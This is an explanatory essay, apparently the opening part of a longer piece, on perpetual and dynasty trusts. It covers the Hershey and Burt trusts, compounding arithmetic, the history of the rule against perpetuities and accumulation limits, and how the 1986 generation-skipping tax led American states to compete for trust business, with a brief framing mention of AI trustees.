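# Perpetual trusts, AI trustees and the indefinite accumulation of wealth

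## What is a trust, and what does endless accumulation require?

A trust is a legal arrangement in which one person, the settlor, hands property to another, the trustee, who must manage it for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. Because the arrangement can outlive the settlor, people have long used trusts to control what happens to their wealth after they die. Some trusts are perpetual, meaning they have no legal end date, or one so distant that it makes no practical difference. A perpetual trust that spends less than it earns will grow, in theory without limit. Law, taxes, legal costs, unfaithful managers and political upheaval have so far limited that growth. An AI trustee, meaning an AI system that makes a trust's decisions, might remove some of these obstacles but not others.

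### One fund and its parts

On 15 November 1909 the chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife, Catherine, signed a deed giving about 486 acres of Pennsylvania farmland to the Hershey Trust Company and its successors "forever", though not for their own use. Under Milton Hershey School's *Second Restated Deed of Trust* (1976), which incorporates later changes, the company holds the property for a permanent institution that houses and educates poor children. Hershey later added his business, and since 1918 a controlling interest in the chocolate company has made up most of the fund, according to the Pennsylvania court opinion *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust*. Tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Milton Hershey School & School Trust* list total assets of $23.4 billion in July 2024.

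The Hersheys were the settlors. The Hershey Trust Company is the trustee and has legal title, so it appears as owner in the land records and on the share register, and it signs when something is sold. Legal title gives a trustee only a limited kind of ownership. Under the UK's *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, which brought an international convention on trusts into British law, trust assets are a separate fund and not part of the trustee's own estate, so the trustee's personal creditors have no claim on them.

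The beneficiaries have the right to benefit from the property. Lawyers call this right an equitable interest, after the English courts of equity that first enforced it. Under the Maine Legislature's *§103. Definitions*, part of the state's trust code, a beneficiary's interest may be "present or future". It may also be contingent, meaning that it depends on an event that might never happen. A trust can therefore provide for people the settlor will never meet.

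Hershey also divided management between the trustee and nine managers, including himself. The managers ran the school and decided how much money it needed, and the trustee could not buy or sell securities without their approval. The two bodies check each other less than this arrangement suggests, because the managers are also directors of the trust company.

A court oversees all this. In 2002, when the trust was preparing to sell its controlling stake, the Pennsylvania attorney general petitioned to make any sale conditional on a court's approval. The county's Orphans' Court, which supervises estates and trusts, barred the trust from agreeing to sell any of the shares until it had ruled on the petition, even though the trustee had legal title to all of them.

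### Private, charitable and purpose trusts

Trusts differ in whom or what they serve, and the difference decides who can go to court when a trustee misbehaves.

A private trust serves particular people. Wellington Burt, a Michigan lumber baron who died in 1919, left most of his fortune in a trust that was to pay out only 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. In the meantime his children got allowances, most of them between $1,000 and $5,000 a year, while his cook got $1,000, according to Kim (2011), in *$100 Million Finally to Be Split Between Descendants*. His relatives had good reason to sue, and as family members they were able to, arguing that Burt had been of unsound mind. The main trust survived but lost some of its assets. All About Estates' *The Goose that Laid the Golden Egg* describes how $5 million of mining-state leases went to children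 and grandchildren early because Minnesota did not allow trusts to last that long, and how a second lawsuit ended in a settlement of nearly $750,000.

A charitable trust serves the public, or some part of it, so no single child can claim a share of the Hershey fund. In 2002 the trust agreed to reforms with the attorney general, and in 2003 the parties largely undid them. The school's alumni association, which former pupils founded in 1930 at Milton Hershey's direction, asked a court to restore the first agreement. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the association could not sue (*In re Milton Hershey School*). The court reasoned that because a charitable trust is meant to benefit the public, private parties generally have too little at stake to enforce it. The attorney general can enforce it, as can members of the charity itself and the rare outsider with a "special interest",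 which the association lacked. Enforcement of a trust worth billions of dollars therefore depends heavily on the attorney general.

A purpose trust has an object but no identifiable beneficiaries. The definition of a trust in the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* includes purpose trusts, since it covers assets held "for a specified purpose" as well as those held for a beneficiary. Charitable trusts are purpose trusts in this wide sense, but lawyers mostly use the term for non-charitable ones, such as a trust to look after a pet or a family grave. These have no beneficiary who can sue to enforce them, so nobody can do so unless the law or the settlor appoints someone. Many legal systems have distrusted them for that reason.

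### Income and capital

The Hersheys' deed distinguishes the fund itself, which trust lawyers call capital, principal or corpus, from the income it yields in rent, interest and dividends. It requires separate accounts for the two and forbids the use of capital for the school's running costs. *America's richest school serves low-income kids* (Fernandez and Keith, 2021) reports that the trust held $17.4 billion, of which about $16 billion was capital and therefore unavailable for those costs.

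On this traditional definition, a rise in the price of a share counts as capital, not income. A fund that holds shares in growing companies can therefore gain value for decades even if its managers spend every dollar of income. The Hershey managers have not spent all of theirs. One clause of Milton Hershey School's deed directs the trustee to apply "the entire net revenue" to the school, but another lets the managers decide how much the school requires and makes their decision final. *Fortune* magazine remarked on an "embarrassingly large surplus" as early as 1934. By 2020 the unspent income had passed $1 billion, and the judge who approved a $350 million plan to spend some of it on preschools spoke of "too many resources", as WITF (2020) reported. The charity set aside almost $900 million of the rest as an emergency reserve.

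Strictly, accumulation means adding income to capital instead of paying it out. The Hershey surplus stays in an account separate from the capital, so it does not quite fit the definition. But the deed requires the trustee to invest whatever the school does not immediately need, so the surplus can compound just as it would if it were added to the capital.

Legal convention determines how much a trust can spend, and legislators can change it. In 1998 Pennsylvania allowed charities to treat between 2% and 7% of their assets' average market value as spendable each year, regardless of the dividends they received. A member of the Hershey board testified in 1999 that the board had chosen 3%, but it never adopted the policy. Fernandez and Keith calculate that doing so would have released an extra $166 million in 2019 alone.

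### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose a fund starts with V₀ dollars, earns a return r each year and spends nothing. After t years it holds

V(t) = V₀(1 + r)^t

A real fund has outgoings. Let p be the payout, f the fees and x the taxes, each as a fraction of the fund's value at the start of the year. Then

V(t) = V₀(1 + r − p − f − x)^t

If r is the return after inflation, the answer is in dollars of constant purchasing power. Because returns vary from year to year, the correct r is their geometric average, the steady rate that would have produced the same final sum. It is lower than the ordinary average whenever returns fluctuate.

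A $1 million fund that earns 5% a year for 200 years, the term Benjamin Franklin set for two of his bequests, grows to about $17.3 billion if nothing is deducted. If payouts, fees and taxes together take two percentage points a year, the fund grows at 3% and ends with about $369 million, roughly a forty-seventh as much. Even a deduction of half a point a year would reduce the $17.3 billion to $6.7 billion.

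This happens because when money is taken out early, the fund also loses everything that money would have earned. A fund growing at 5% doubles about every 14 years, or about 14 times in two centuries. At 3%, it doubles about every 23 years, or about eight and a half times over the same period.

The Hershey trust has unusually small deductions. As a charity, it pays no federal or state income tax. The deed limits the trustee's commission to 5% of income or $1,000 a year, whichever is less, and the filings on ProPublica still show a payment of exactly $1,000, about $4 for every $100 million of assets. Board members also receive at least $110,000 a year each. Fernandez and Keith found from twenty years of tax documents that the charity spent on average 2.2% of its wealth a year on the school, while endowments and foundations typically spend 4% to 5%. With a 5% return and no other costs, the formula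 shows that a fund paying out 2.2% a year grows about 250-fold in two centuries, while one paying out 4.5% grows less than threefold.

The trust's actual growth was faster still. Its assets rose from $4.5 billion to more than $17 billion over about twenty years (Spotlight PA, 2021), or roughly 7% a year before inflation, after it had paid the school's bills. But twenty years is a short sample, and much of the money is invested in one company. In the year to July 2024, revenue exceeded expenses by $444 million, but net assets fell by about $900 million, presumably because the investments lost market value.

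### Fixed and open-ended mandates

How long a fund has reason to keep growing depends on its settlor's instructions. A fixed mandate has a definite purpose, target or end point. Burt's fixed mandate was to hold the money until 21 years after a particular grandchild's death, then divide it. The grandchild died in November 1989. In 2011 twelve descendants, aged 19 to 94, shared between $100 million and $110 million, according to CBS News' *Millionaire's heirs get inheritance after 92 yrs* (2011), and the trustee's task was over. An attorney told Kim that Burt probably chose 21 years because of the rule against perpetuities, the common-law limit on how far into the future a settlor can postpone the vesting of property.

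An open-ended mandate is never completed, and more resources always help to carry it out. The Hershey deed comes close, because it provides for as many poor children as the income can support and for admitting more as the income grows. A judge who considered the deed in 1999 thought this intention clear. The mandate does have a limit, because the number of poor children is finite, but the school had roughly 2,100 pupils in 2021, far below that limit.

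Open-ended instructions leave managers with the hard decision of when to spend. At a net return of 5%, a manager who waits 14 years can support twice as many children, provided that the cost of schooling each child has not also risen. The same argument will apply again 14 years later, and a manager who always accepts it will never spend anything. The Hersheys prevented that extreme by dedicating the income to the school. Milton Hershey School's *Keeping the Hersheys' Legacy Alive* gives the trust company's purpose as providing for students today while assuring that the trust continues in perpetuity. The managers decide how to balance these aims. Under the same clause, enrolment was about the same in 1999 as in the 1950s, then doubled over the next twenty years.

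### Five conditions for endless accumulation

A fund must meet five conditions to compound indefinitely under a dead founder's mandate. The following sections test each one.

1. The law allows the duration. If a court or statute can end the trust on a certain date, compounding stops there.
2. Nothing forces the income out. The pressure could come from the settlor's own terms, from a legal minimum on spending, or from beneficiaries who go to court.
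3. Net returns stay positive and keep pace with the economy. A fund that grows at 3% a year in an economy growing at 2% multiplies its share of that economy sevenfold in 200 years. If the economy grows at 4%, the share shrinks to a seventh of what it was, however many dollars the fund holds.
4. The managers stay faithful. Each generation of trustees has to follow the mandate without stealing from the fund or quietly swapping the founder's aims for its own. An AI trustee would bear most directly on this condition.
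5. Property rights survive. The fund needs a state, or a succession of states, that goes on recognising its title through wars, revolutions and changes of regime.

The conditions must all hold at the same time, without interruption, because a fund that loses its capital has nothing left to compound. Small annual risks therefore build up over time, much as small fees do. A fund with a 1% chance each year of confiscation, dissolution or ruinous theft has about a 13% chance of lasting two centuries.

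## Why did the law limit how long a trust could last?

For about three centuries, English law and the legal systems derived from it kept private trusts from meeting the first of these conditions. A settlor could control property after death, but only for a period tied to the lifetimes of people already alive. This limit, the rule against perpetuities, came out of a long conflict between landowners who wanted their estates to stay in the family and heirs who wanted to be free to sell.

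### From family land to a single rule

In 1285 Parliament allowed landowners to entail their land, so that it passed from each holder to his descendants and no holder could sell it or leave it by will. The Irish Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Rule Against Perpetuities and Cognate Rules* (2000) describes what followed as a duel between settlors, who set the terms on which land passed, and later holders. By the fifteenth century a holder could escape an entail through a sham lawsuit in which a court declared him the full owner. Landowners' lawyers turned to gifts that depended on future events, such as a transfer to a younger son if an elder one died childless. After 1536 some of these conditional interests fell outside the courts' existing controls, and a settlor could in principle string them together for ever.

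A quarrel between brothers, the Duke of Norfolk's Case, led the courts to set a limit. In 1647 the Earl of Arundel made a settlement of the barony of Greystoke. His eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable and unlikely to marry. The earl gave his second son, Henry, the benefit of a 200-year lease of the barony. But if Thomas died childless in Henry's lifetime, so that Henry inherited the earldom, the lease would go to a younger brother, Charles. Thomas did die childless, in 1677. Henry, by then Duke of Norfolk, had the lease transferred to himself, and Charles sued.

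Lord Nottingham, who as Lord Chancellor headed the court of equity, decided for Charles against the advice of the three chief judges sitting with him. In *The Arguments of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham* (1685), he defined a perpetuity as a settlement with future interests that the present holder has no power to break. He argued that such settlements "fight against God" because they assume a stability that human affairs lack. But Charles's interest would take effect within Henry's lifetime or not at all, and Nottingham thought a man should be able to provide for family events "within his view and prospect". He left the outer limit open, saying he would stop "wherever any visible inconvenience doth appear".

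He died in 1682. His successor reversed the decision, but the House of Lords restored it in June 1685, according to the Ames Foundation's *Estates and Future Interests 16th and 17th Century Style*, an outline for a course on English legal history. The outline treats the case as a victory for long settlements. That is fair, because Charles won and settlors learned that a condition confined to one lifetime was safe.

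Judges took another century and a half to fix the limit. *The Rise of the Perpetual Trust* (Dukeminier and Krier, 2003) explains that the courts let a father's judgment bind the relatives he knew because he could assess them, but he could know nothing about people not yet born. The courts later allowed extra time while an heir was under age. In 1833 they settled on a flat 21 extra years, even if no heir was under age.

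The American legal scholar John Chipman Gray gave the rule its classic wording in 1886. An interest is valid only if it must vest, if at all, within 21 years of the end of some "life in being", meaning a person alive when the interest was created. An interest vests when it is certain who will take the property and in what share, and no conditions remain to be met. The words "if at all" mean that a gift may fail without breaking the rule, which forbids gifts that could stay undecided beyond that period.

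### A gift to the first child to reach 25

Suppose a will takes effect in 2000 and leaves a fund to the first of A's children to reach 25. A is alive and has one daughter, aged 10. A court applying the classic rule asks whether the gift could possibly vest too late.

1. The relevant lives in being are A and the daughter.
2. A could have a son in 2001. He is not a life in being, because he was born after the will took effect.
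3. A and the daughter could both die in 2002. The permitted period would then end 21 years later, in 2023.
4. The son would reach 25 in 2026, three years too late.

The gift is therefore void from the start, and the fund falls back into the estate. The court decides on what could happen as seen from 2000, even though the daughter will probably turn 25 in 2015 and A may never have another child.

If the age is 21, the gift is safe. The explanatory notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009) give the reason: A cannot have children after death, so any child of A who ever reaches 21 must do so within 21 years of A's death. In the sequence above the son would turn 21 in 2022, with a year to spare. (The law adds the length of a pregnancy where a child is born after its father's death.)

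The age of 25 makes the gift invalid only because A might die leaving a child under four. If A had died before the will took effect, the same gift would be valid, because all of A's children would be lives in being and whether each reached 25 would be settled within that child's own lifetime.

### Vesting and duration

Strictly, the rule limits only how long interests can remain unvested, although people often describe it as a limit on how long a trust can last. The Law Reform Commission distinguishes property that has vested "in possession", which the owner can enjoy now, from property that has vested "in interest", which already belongs to someone who must wait for an earlier interest to end. Property need only vest in interest to satisfy the rule.

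A trust might pay income to A for life, then to A's children for their lives, and then give the capital to a named friend, B. B's interest vests immediately, and if B dies before receiving the capital, the interest passes to B's estate. The children's interests vest by the time A dies. But a child born after the trust began might outlive A by 80 years, and the trust would lawfully continue all that time.

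The rule against perpetuities ends private trusts indirectly. Once every interest has vested and the last person with a life interest has died, the capital belongs outright to somebody, and the trustee must hand it over. Dukeminier and Krier note that lawyers therefore commonly speak as if a trust could last only for the perpetuity period.

In 1982, Manitoba's law reform commission gave an example of a true limit on duration, under which no trust could last more than 100 years and whoever was then enjoying the property would become its absolute owner. English law has a duration rule for non-charitable purpose trusts, which have no beneficiary in whom the property could vest. The UK's *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* expressly leaves that rule in place.

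Even under the classic rule, a well-advised settlor could make a trust last a long time. Wellington Burt's trust, measured by his grandchildren's lives, held most of his fortune for about 91 years. A settlor may also measure the period by the lives of people with no connection to the trust. Lawyers often name the living descendants of a British monarch, because reference books record their births and deaths, though some in Ireland have used the family of the politician Éamon de Valera. In a large group that includes babies, someone will probably live past 90, and the trust can continue for 21 years after the last of the group dies.

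### The separate limit on accumulation

The perpetuity rule left settlors free to accumulate income until the property vested. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, directed in his will that his fortune compound throughout the lives of descendants living at his death, and the courts upheld the will. According to the Ministry of Justice, the public objected that none of those descendants could benefit from the estate. People also feared that endless accumulation could concentrate enough private wealth to compromise the nation's economic independence, or even threaten the power of the Crown.

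Parliament responded with the Accumulations Act 1800. In the form that Parliament re-enacted in 1925, the limit let a settlor choose one of four periods for accumulation:

- the settlor's own life;
- 21 years from the settlor's death;
- the childhood of anyone living, or already conceived, at that death;
- the childhood of anyone who would have been entitled to the income as an adult.

Parliament added two similar periods in 1964 for trusts that people made during their lifetimes.

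A trust had to satisfy both the perpetuity rule and the limit on accumulation. Suppose a settlor left a fund in her will to whichever grandchildren were alive when the last of her children died, and told the trustee to accumulate the income until then. The gift satisfied the perpetuity rule because it would vest at the end of a life in being, perhaps 70 years later. But accumulation had to stop after 21 years, if that was the period that applied. The trustee then paid the income to whoever would have received it without the direction to accumulate. Exceeding the accumulation limit invalidated only the excess years of accumulation, whereas breaking the perpetuity rule invalidated the whole gift.

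The shorter limit mattered more for compounding. A fund that earns 5% a year and pays nothing out grows almost threefold in 21 years, but about 85-fold in the 91 years of Burt's trust.

The accumulation limit applied only to income, so it did not cover a rise in the value of the trust's land or shares. It also did not forbid trustees to keep income as an administrative reserve, which the Ministry of Justice distinguishes from accumulation.

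Where no statute applied, courts could use the perpetuity period to stop accumulation. A Pennsylvania testator set up a fund to lend money to farmers and mechanics. The interest was to fund further loans, and any surplus would perhaps go to a hospital for widows and single women. In *Hillyard v. Miller* (1849), Chief Justice Gibson held the trust void even assuming the lending was charitable. He reasoned that borrowers would never run out, so the fund would eventually "draw into its vortex all the property in the state". He conceded that the fund would become intolerable before it reached that extreme, but thought the harm would outweigh any good its charity might do. Because Pennsylvania had no equivalent of the 1800 Act, he could not shorten the trust to a lawful length, so the whole trust failed.

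By Gibson's reasoning, the perpetuity rule is the only limit on accumulation in a place with no separate statute restricting it. A legislature there that repealed the rule without replacing it would therefore remove the limits on both how long a trust can last and how long it can accumulate wealth.

### Why have a limit at all?

The oldest argument for the limit is that it makes land easier to sell. Few people will buy land if a stranger might claim it when some future event occurs, so conditional interests keep land from those who would make better use of it. This argument has lost most of its force for trusts. The wealthy now hold mainly shares and other securities, and Dukeminier and Krier observe that trustees almost always have the power to sell trust property and reinvest the proceeds. The assets can therefore be traded however long the trust lasts.

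The American scholar Lewis Simes defended the rule as a balance between generations. If the living can tie up all existing capital indefinitely, he argued, people born later will have nothing to leave except what they save from their own income. Thomas Jefferson and Adam Smith held similar views. The law professor Thomas Gallanis, whose criticisms Dukeminier and Krier set out, doubts that future beneficiaries would all prefer to own the property outright. Children, people who manage money badly and people with creditors may be better off with a trust. Gallanis also objects that Simes considers only the wishes of present and future property owners and ignores people who own nothing. But including them could support a stricter limit, on grounds of equality.

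Lawmakers limited accumulation in particular because they worried about concentrated wealth. The Scottish Law Commission lists several harms that such limits are meant to prevent, including economic distortion, vast fortunes for people not yet born and the disinheritance of living relatives. Dukeminier and Krier found no evidence that private trusts give trustees undue economic power, because trustees control only a small fraction of the capital available for investment. But legal limits had shaped nearly all the trusts they could observe. They report that people seldom created perpetual trusts before 1986, even in the three American states that allowed them. Their finding is therefore weak evidence about the economic power of a private fund that compounds for centuries.

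Nottingham's point about human affairs has lasted best. The Law Reform Commission thought the strongest justification for the rule was that circumstances will change during a very long trust in ways its settlor did not, and perhaps could not, foresee. It still recommended abolishing the rule and introducing a new law to let courts approve changes to a trust's terms. Such changes would deal with outdated instructions more precisely than a fixed deadline does, if somebody has both the right and a reason to go to court.

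### Gravel pits and other casualties

The rule did much of its damage to people who were not trying to found a dynasty. One testator left property to whichever of his descendants were alive when his gravel pits ran out. An English court struck down the gift because the digging might have taken more than 21 years, although the pits were empty six years after his death. Another left property to a volunteer regiment "on the appointment of the next lieutenant-colonel". That gift failed because the post might in theory have stayed vacant for 21 years. Courts also presumed that a person of 70 could have another child, and voided gifts to grandchildren for that reason. The rule also applied to business arrangements, including options to buy land or shares and, until legislatures intervened, pension schemes.

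Such results made the rule notorious. In 1952 the Harvard professor W. Barton Leach called it a "technicality-ridden legal nightmare". A skilled lawyer could get around it by adding a clause naming royal lives, while an amateur will-writer could break it by accident. The Law Reform Commission questioned the value of a rule that lawyers could avoid without anyone changing their behaviour. The Law Reform Commission of Saskatchewan concluded that the social concerns behind the perpetuity and accumulation rules no longer held, and recommended abolishing both rules.

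Another objection is that any limit overrides the owner's wishes. Simes accepted that people should generally be free to dispose of their property as they please, but pointed out that later generations are entitled to the same freedom. The longer a settlor controls the property, the longer the people who would otherwise own it go without that freedom.

### Reforms that kept a limit

Leach's remedy was to "wait and see". A court would strike down a gift only once it was clear that the gift could not vest in time, not merely because it might fail to. Pennsylvania adopted the idea in 1947 and England in 1964. The 1964 English statute also let settlors choose a fixed period of up to 80 years instead of one based on lives in being. Under "wait and see", the daughter in the worked example could take the fund in 2015, and the gift would fail only if the unlikely run of births and deaths actually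 happened.

Under wait-and-see, someone has to keep track of the measuring lives, possibly for decades. The Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities of 1986, a model law for American states, avoids this by using a fixed period. A gift is valid if it satisfies the classic rule or actually vests within 90 years. Otherwise, a court rewrites it to come as close as possible to the settlor's plan. The drafters chose 90 years because it was roughly the average time that wait-and-see would have allowed. By 2018, 31 American jurisdictions had adopted the model law, though several have since exempted trusts from it or repealed it.

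Dukeminier and Krier think the fixed period did more harm than its drafters intended. The old formula expressed a principle, that settlors may control property for the people they know and for the childhood of the next generation. The 90-year period expresses no such principle, so legislators can easily replace it with a longer one. In 2001, Washington State moved to 150 years and Florida to 360. Simes had warned in 1953 that wait-and-see would eventually destroy the rule.

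England also moved to a fixed period. In 1998 its Law Commission proposed 125 years, probably the longest period that settlors could already obtain by naming royal lives. The 2009 Act applied that period to almost all new trusts, whatever their terms say, and kept the wait-and-see rule. Trustees with discretion over who receives the property must also exercise it within the 125 years. Older trusts generally keep the rules that applied when they began, but trustees who cannot work out whether the measuring lives have ended may opt for a fixed 100 years.

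The same Act abolished the accumulation limit for new private trusts and kept a 21-year limit only for charitable ones. A new private English trust can therefore accumulate income for the whole perpetuity period. A fund that earned 5% a year and paid nothing out would grow about 445-fold in 125 years.

Other common-law jurisdictions differ on the rule. Queensland adopted a 125-year period in August 2025, while New South Wales allows 80 years with wait-and-see. South Australia has abolished the rule, and Ireland did so in December 2009. Competition for trust business is now one of the pressures for change. Gibraltar still has the rule, but Phillips and Grant argue in *Rethinking Gibraltar's trust law and abolishing perpetuities* that the territory may lose business if it keeps the rule while competitors such as the Cayman Islands drop theirs.

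## How did family trusts become perpetual?

Most of the American states that allow perpetual trusts dropped the perpetuity rule after 1986, when Congress introduced a new tax on inherited fortunes. The tax had an exemption that was worth more the longer a trust lasted, which gave wealthy families a reason to want dynasty trusts (perpetual or very long trusts for a settlor's descendants). States began competing to supply them.

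### An exemption with no time limit

The federal government has taxed large estates since 1916, but only on property the dead person could pass on. Someone who receives a trust's income for life has nothing to pass on, because the right ends at death. Lawyers used this gap for seventy years. A settlor would leave a fund that paid income to a daughter, then to her children, and finally distributed the capital to her grandchildren. Dukeminier and Krier explain that the settlor's estate paid tax at the start, and the next estate tax might not fall due for more than a hundred years.

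Congress closed the gap in 1986 with the generation-skipping transfer tax. In this example, the tax is due when the daughter dies and again when her children die, at the top estate tax rate, now 40%. But Congress also gave each settlor an exemption, initially $1 million. A trust funded within that exemption is free from estate, gift and generation-skipping tax for as long as it lasts, however much it grows.

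The tax code sets no limit on how long a trust can last. Congress left that to state perpetuity law. When it first tried to tax generation-skipping transfers, in 1976, its staff noted that most states limited how long trusts could last.

The exemption is now much larger. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, the estate of someone who dies in 2026 can pass on $15 million free of tax, and Parker Tax Publishing gives the same figure for the generation-skipping exemption. A married couple can therefore shelter $30 million. The estate tax figure rises to $15.48 million in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026). A couple can shelter more by using the exemption to fund a life insurance policy that the trust owns. When the second of them dies, the payout goes to the trust free of transfer tax, according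 to Cronan's *And the Heirs of His Trust Corpus*.

Suppose a settlor puts $15 million into an exempt trust that earns 5% a year after inflation, income tax and fees, and pays nothing out. After 100 years it holds about $1.97 billion. If a 40% tax fell due every 25 years, the fund would keep six-tenths of its value on each of four occasions:

$15 million × 1.05¹⁰⁰ × 0.6⁴ ≈ $256 million

The tax has the same effect as an annual charge of about 2.1 percentage points. In a 2005 book on Delaware dynasty trusts, Richard Nenno made a similar comparison at the higher tax rate of the time, in which $1 million grew over a century to $131.5 million without the tax and $10.4 million with it. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2005) repeat these figures in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* but are sceptical of the assumptions behind them.

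Both comparisons exaggerate the advantage for a real family, because heirs who owned the money outright would have their own exemptions. If two children split the $51 million that the fund in the example holds after 25 years, and the exemption has kept pace with inflation, each could leave about $25 million and owe tax on only $10 million.

The advantage also comes late, because a trust that obeyed the old rule could already avoid the tax for about a century. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach calculate that if a settlor has a living grandchild, the first people in that branch of the family to gain from repeal are the settlor's great-great-grandchildren.

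### How states competed

A settlor can live in one state and use the trust law of another. The settlor usually names a trustee in the chosen state, gives that trustee custody of the assets and writes the choice of law into the trust deed. This is easy when the assets are shares and bonds. The chosen state's banks and trust companies then collect the fees, which is why banking associations campaigned for repeal of the rule against perpetuities. State treasuries gained much less, because no state charged for the creation of a private trust and several of the leading ones did not tax the income of trusts from out of state.

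Idaho, Wisconsin and South Dakota had dropped the rule before 1986 for reasons unrelated to the new tax. Delaware followed in 1995, and the official summary of its bill cited the "competitive advantage" those three states had gained. Eight more states authorised perpetual trusts between 1997 and 2000, including New Jersey, where the bankers' association sponsored the legislation. By the end of 2004, twenty states allowed them. *One Trust, Two Taxes* (Kades, 2023) puts the number at more than half of the states, including those that have kept a limit on duration that is too long to matter.

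The permitted length of a trust varies by state. South Dakota has no limit. Delaware's 1995 law set none for personal property, which includes shares and bonds, but kept a limit of 110 years for land. Alaska lets trusts control property for 1,000 years, and Utah and Wyoming had also chosen 1,000 years by 2005. Florida's move to 360 years in 2001 was a compromise between banks that wanted to abolish the limit and legislators who wanted to keep one. Adam Hirsch, a law professor in Florida, told Dukeminier of a rumour that the legislators had multiplied the uniform law's 90 years by four. Hirsch could not vouch for the story but was sure that the number was arbitrary.

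Repeal also affected the law on accumulation. Delaware, Illinois and South Dakota addressed accumulation expressly in their statutes. The law in other states was less clear in 2005, but Sitkoff and Schanzenbach argue that a state that extends the perpetuity period should also extend the time allowed for accumulation. If they are right, an American trustee can often add income to capital for centuries.

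South Dakota has benefited especially from the competition. Dukeminier and Krier describe a trust company there that kept the records, executed the trades and administered the trusts locally, while clients used lawyers and investment managers in other states. (A similar division of roles might let an AI manage a trust's money without being its trustee.) Firms in the state managed more than $367 billion of trust assets at the end of 2020, according to a *Forbes* report that Cronan quotes. That total covers trust assets generally, not just those in dynasty trusts.

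### Did the money move because of tax?

Private trusts leave no public record, and scholars had assumed nobody could measure the effect of repeal. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach found a partial substitute in the annual reports that banks and other regulated institutions file with federal agencies. They used these reports to find the total trust assets and number of accounts in each state from 1985 to 2003.

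The study used differences-in-differences, comparing the change in a state's trust assets after it repealed the rule against perpetuities with the change over the same period in states that had kept the rule. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of national changes such as a rise in the stock market. The study also adjusted for population, personal income and other changes in trust law.

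Repealing the rule against perpetuities increased a state's reported trust assets by about $6 billion on average, or roughly 20%. Allowing each state its own underlying trend reduced the estimate to $4 billion. Seventeen states repealed the rule in the period, so the $6 billion estimate implies that about $100 billion moved, a tenth of all the trust assets in the reports. That total is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from $11 billion to $200 billion. It may also be too low, because it leaves out trustees who did not report to the banking agencies.

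All of the observable increase went to states that repealed the rule and did not tax the income of nonresidents' trusts. Maryland, for example, repealed the rule in 1998 but taxed these trusts, and its average account remained far smaller than Delaware's.

Repeal had also attracted little business before the federal tax existed. South Dakota, Idaho and Wisconsin already allowed perpetual trusts in 1985, but their average trust accounts held $228,000, $224,000 and $257,000, against $393,000 nationally. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2006), in *Perpetuities or Taxes?*, tested the earlier period more formally, again found that repeal had brought states no extra trust business, and concluded that the 1986 tax prompted the rise of the perpetual trust. The tax created the demand, and differences in state law determined which states received the money. The evidence for the earlier period comes from only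 three states, and South Dakota had repealed the rule just three years before the tax, but it agrees with the later pattern.

The $100 billion includes more than perpetual, tax-exempt wealth. In Illinois, the average account rose from $1.4 million to nearly $2.5 million within two years of repeal. That was well above the exemption at the time, so taxable money must have gone into many of the new accounts too. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach suspect that clients who came for a dynasty trust moved the rest of their trust business to the same institution because larger accounts are charged lower percentage fees. The data also don't distinguish new trusts from old ones that moved between states.

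### Do dynasty trusts accumulate?

Nobody has measured how much dynasty trusts save. Kades points out that no state requires settlors to register them, and the banking reports that Sitkoff and Schanzenbach used cover assets and accounts, not payouts. Even the oldest trusts designed around the 1986 exemption are only about forty years old. Trustees' incentives are easier to describe, and they conflict.

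Money in an exempt trust stays exempt from transfer tax. It loses that protection once a beneficiary receives it, and whatever the beneficiary has not spent by death may be taxed. A trustee who wants to keep the family's tax bill low over several generations therefore has reason to pay out only what beneficiaries will spend.

Income tax, by contrast, discourages trusts from keeping their income. A trust pays tax on the income it keeps, while a beneficiary pays tax on income that the trust receives and distributes in the same year. The top federal rate of 37% applies to a trust's income above $16,000 in 2026, according to Evans Legal's *Official Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. A single person will not reach that rate in 2027 until their income passes $661,375. If a trust holds bonds yielding 4% and keeps all the interest, tax reduces the return by about 1.5 percentage points a year. The tax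 on shares can be much smaller, because a gain is generally taxable only when the trustee sells.

Sitkoff and Schanzenbach think accumulating income can still make sense. Income tax slows a fund's growth, whereas transfer tax takes a large part of the capital, at rates of up to 47% when they were writing. A trust must also keep some income to maintain its value after inflation.

Trustees' fees are a smaller drain. Under the Northern Trust Company's published scale in 2004, the annual fee was $28,500 on a $3 million trust and $67,500 on $10 million. On $15 million it would be $90,000, or 0.6%. If the 5% return in the earlier example were before this fee, the fund would reach about $1.1 billion in a century instead of $1.97 billion. In practice the percentage would fall as the fund grew, and large clients could negotiate a lower one.

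The settlor's terms matter more than any of these costs. Kades notes that a settlor can give trustees complete discretion over income and capital, or set rules that leave them none. With full discretion, no beneficiary has a fixed claim to the income, so a trustee may let it build up. But the typical tax-planned trust also contains a special power of appointment. This lets a beneficiary choose, usually by will, which descendants receive the property next and whether they receive it outright or in a further trust. The beneficiary cannot use the power to take the property personally, so tax law does not treat it as the beneficiary's own.

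Such powers help a family adapt, but any generation that holds one can break up the fund, which makes the trust an unreliable way to carry out a founder's wishes after death. A founder determined to keep the wealth compounding would leave these powers out and accept the risk that rigid instructions will become harmful or absurd.

### What happens as descendants multiply?

Waggoner (2011), in *From Here to Eternity*, argues against perpetual trusts mainly by projecting how the number of beneficiaries grows with each generation while their genetic connection to the settlor shrinks. Waggoner also led the drafting of the uniform law with its 90-year period.

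A simple version of the calculation assumes that every descendant has two children with someone from outside the family, and that generations are 25 years apart. The number of one settlor's descendants then doubles each generation, even though two children per couple would only keep a whole population at the same size. The table applies this to a trust that starts with $15 million and divides the fund among the newest generation alone. In the last column, the trust earns 5% and spends 3%.

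| Years | Newest generation | Average genetic share | Fund per person, 5% growth | Fund per person, 2% growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 16 | 6.25% | $123 million | $6.8 million |
| 200 | 256 | 0.39% | $1.0 billion | $3.1 million |
| 300 | 4,096 | 0.02% | $8.3 billion | $1.4 million |

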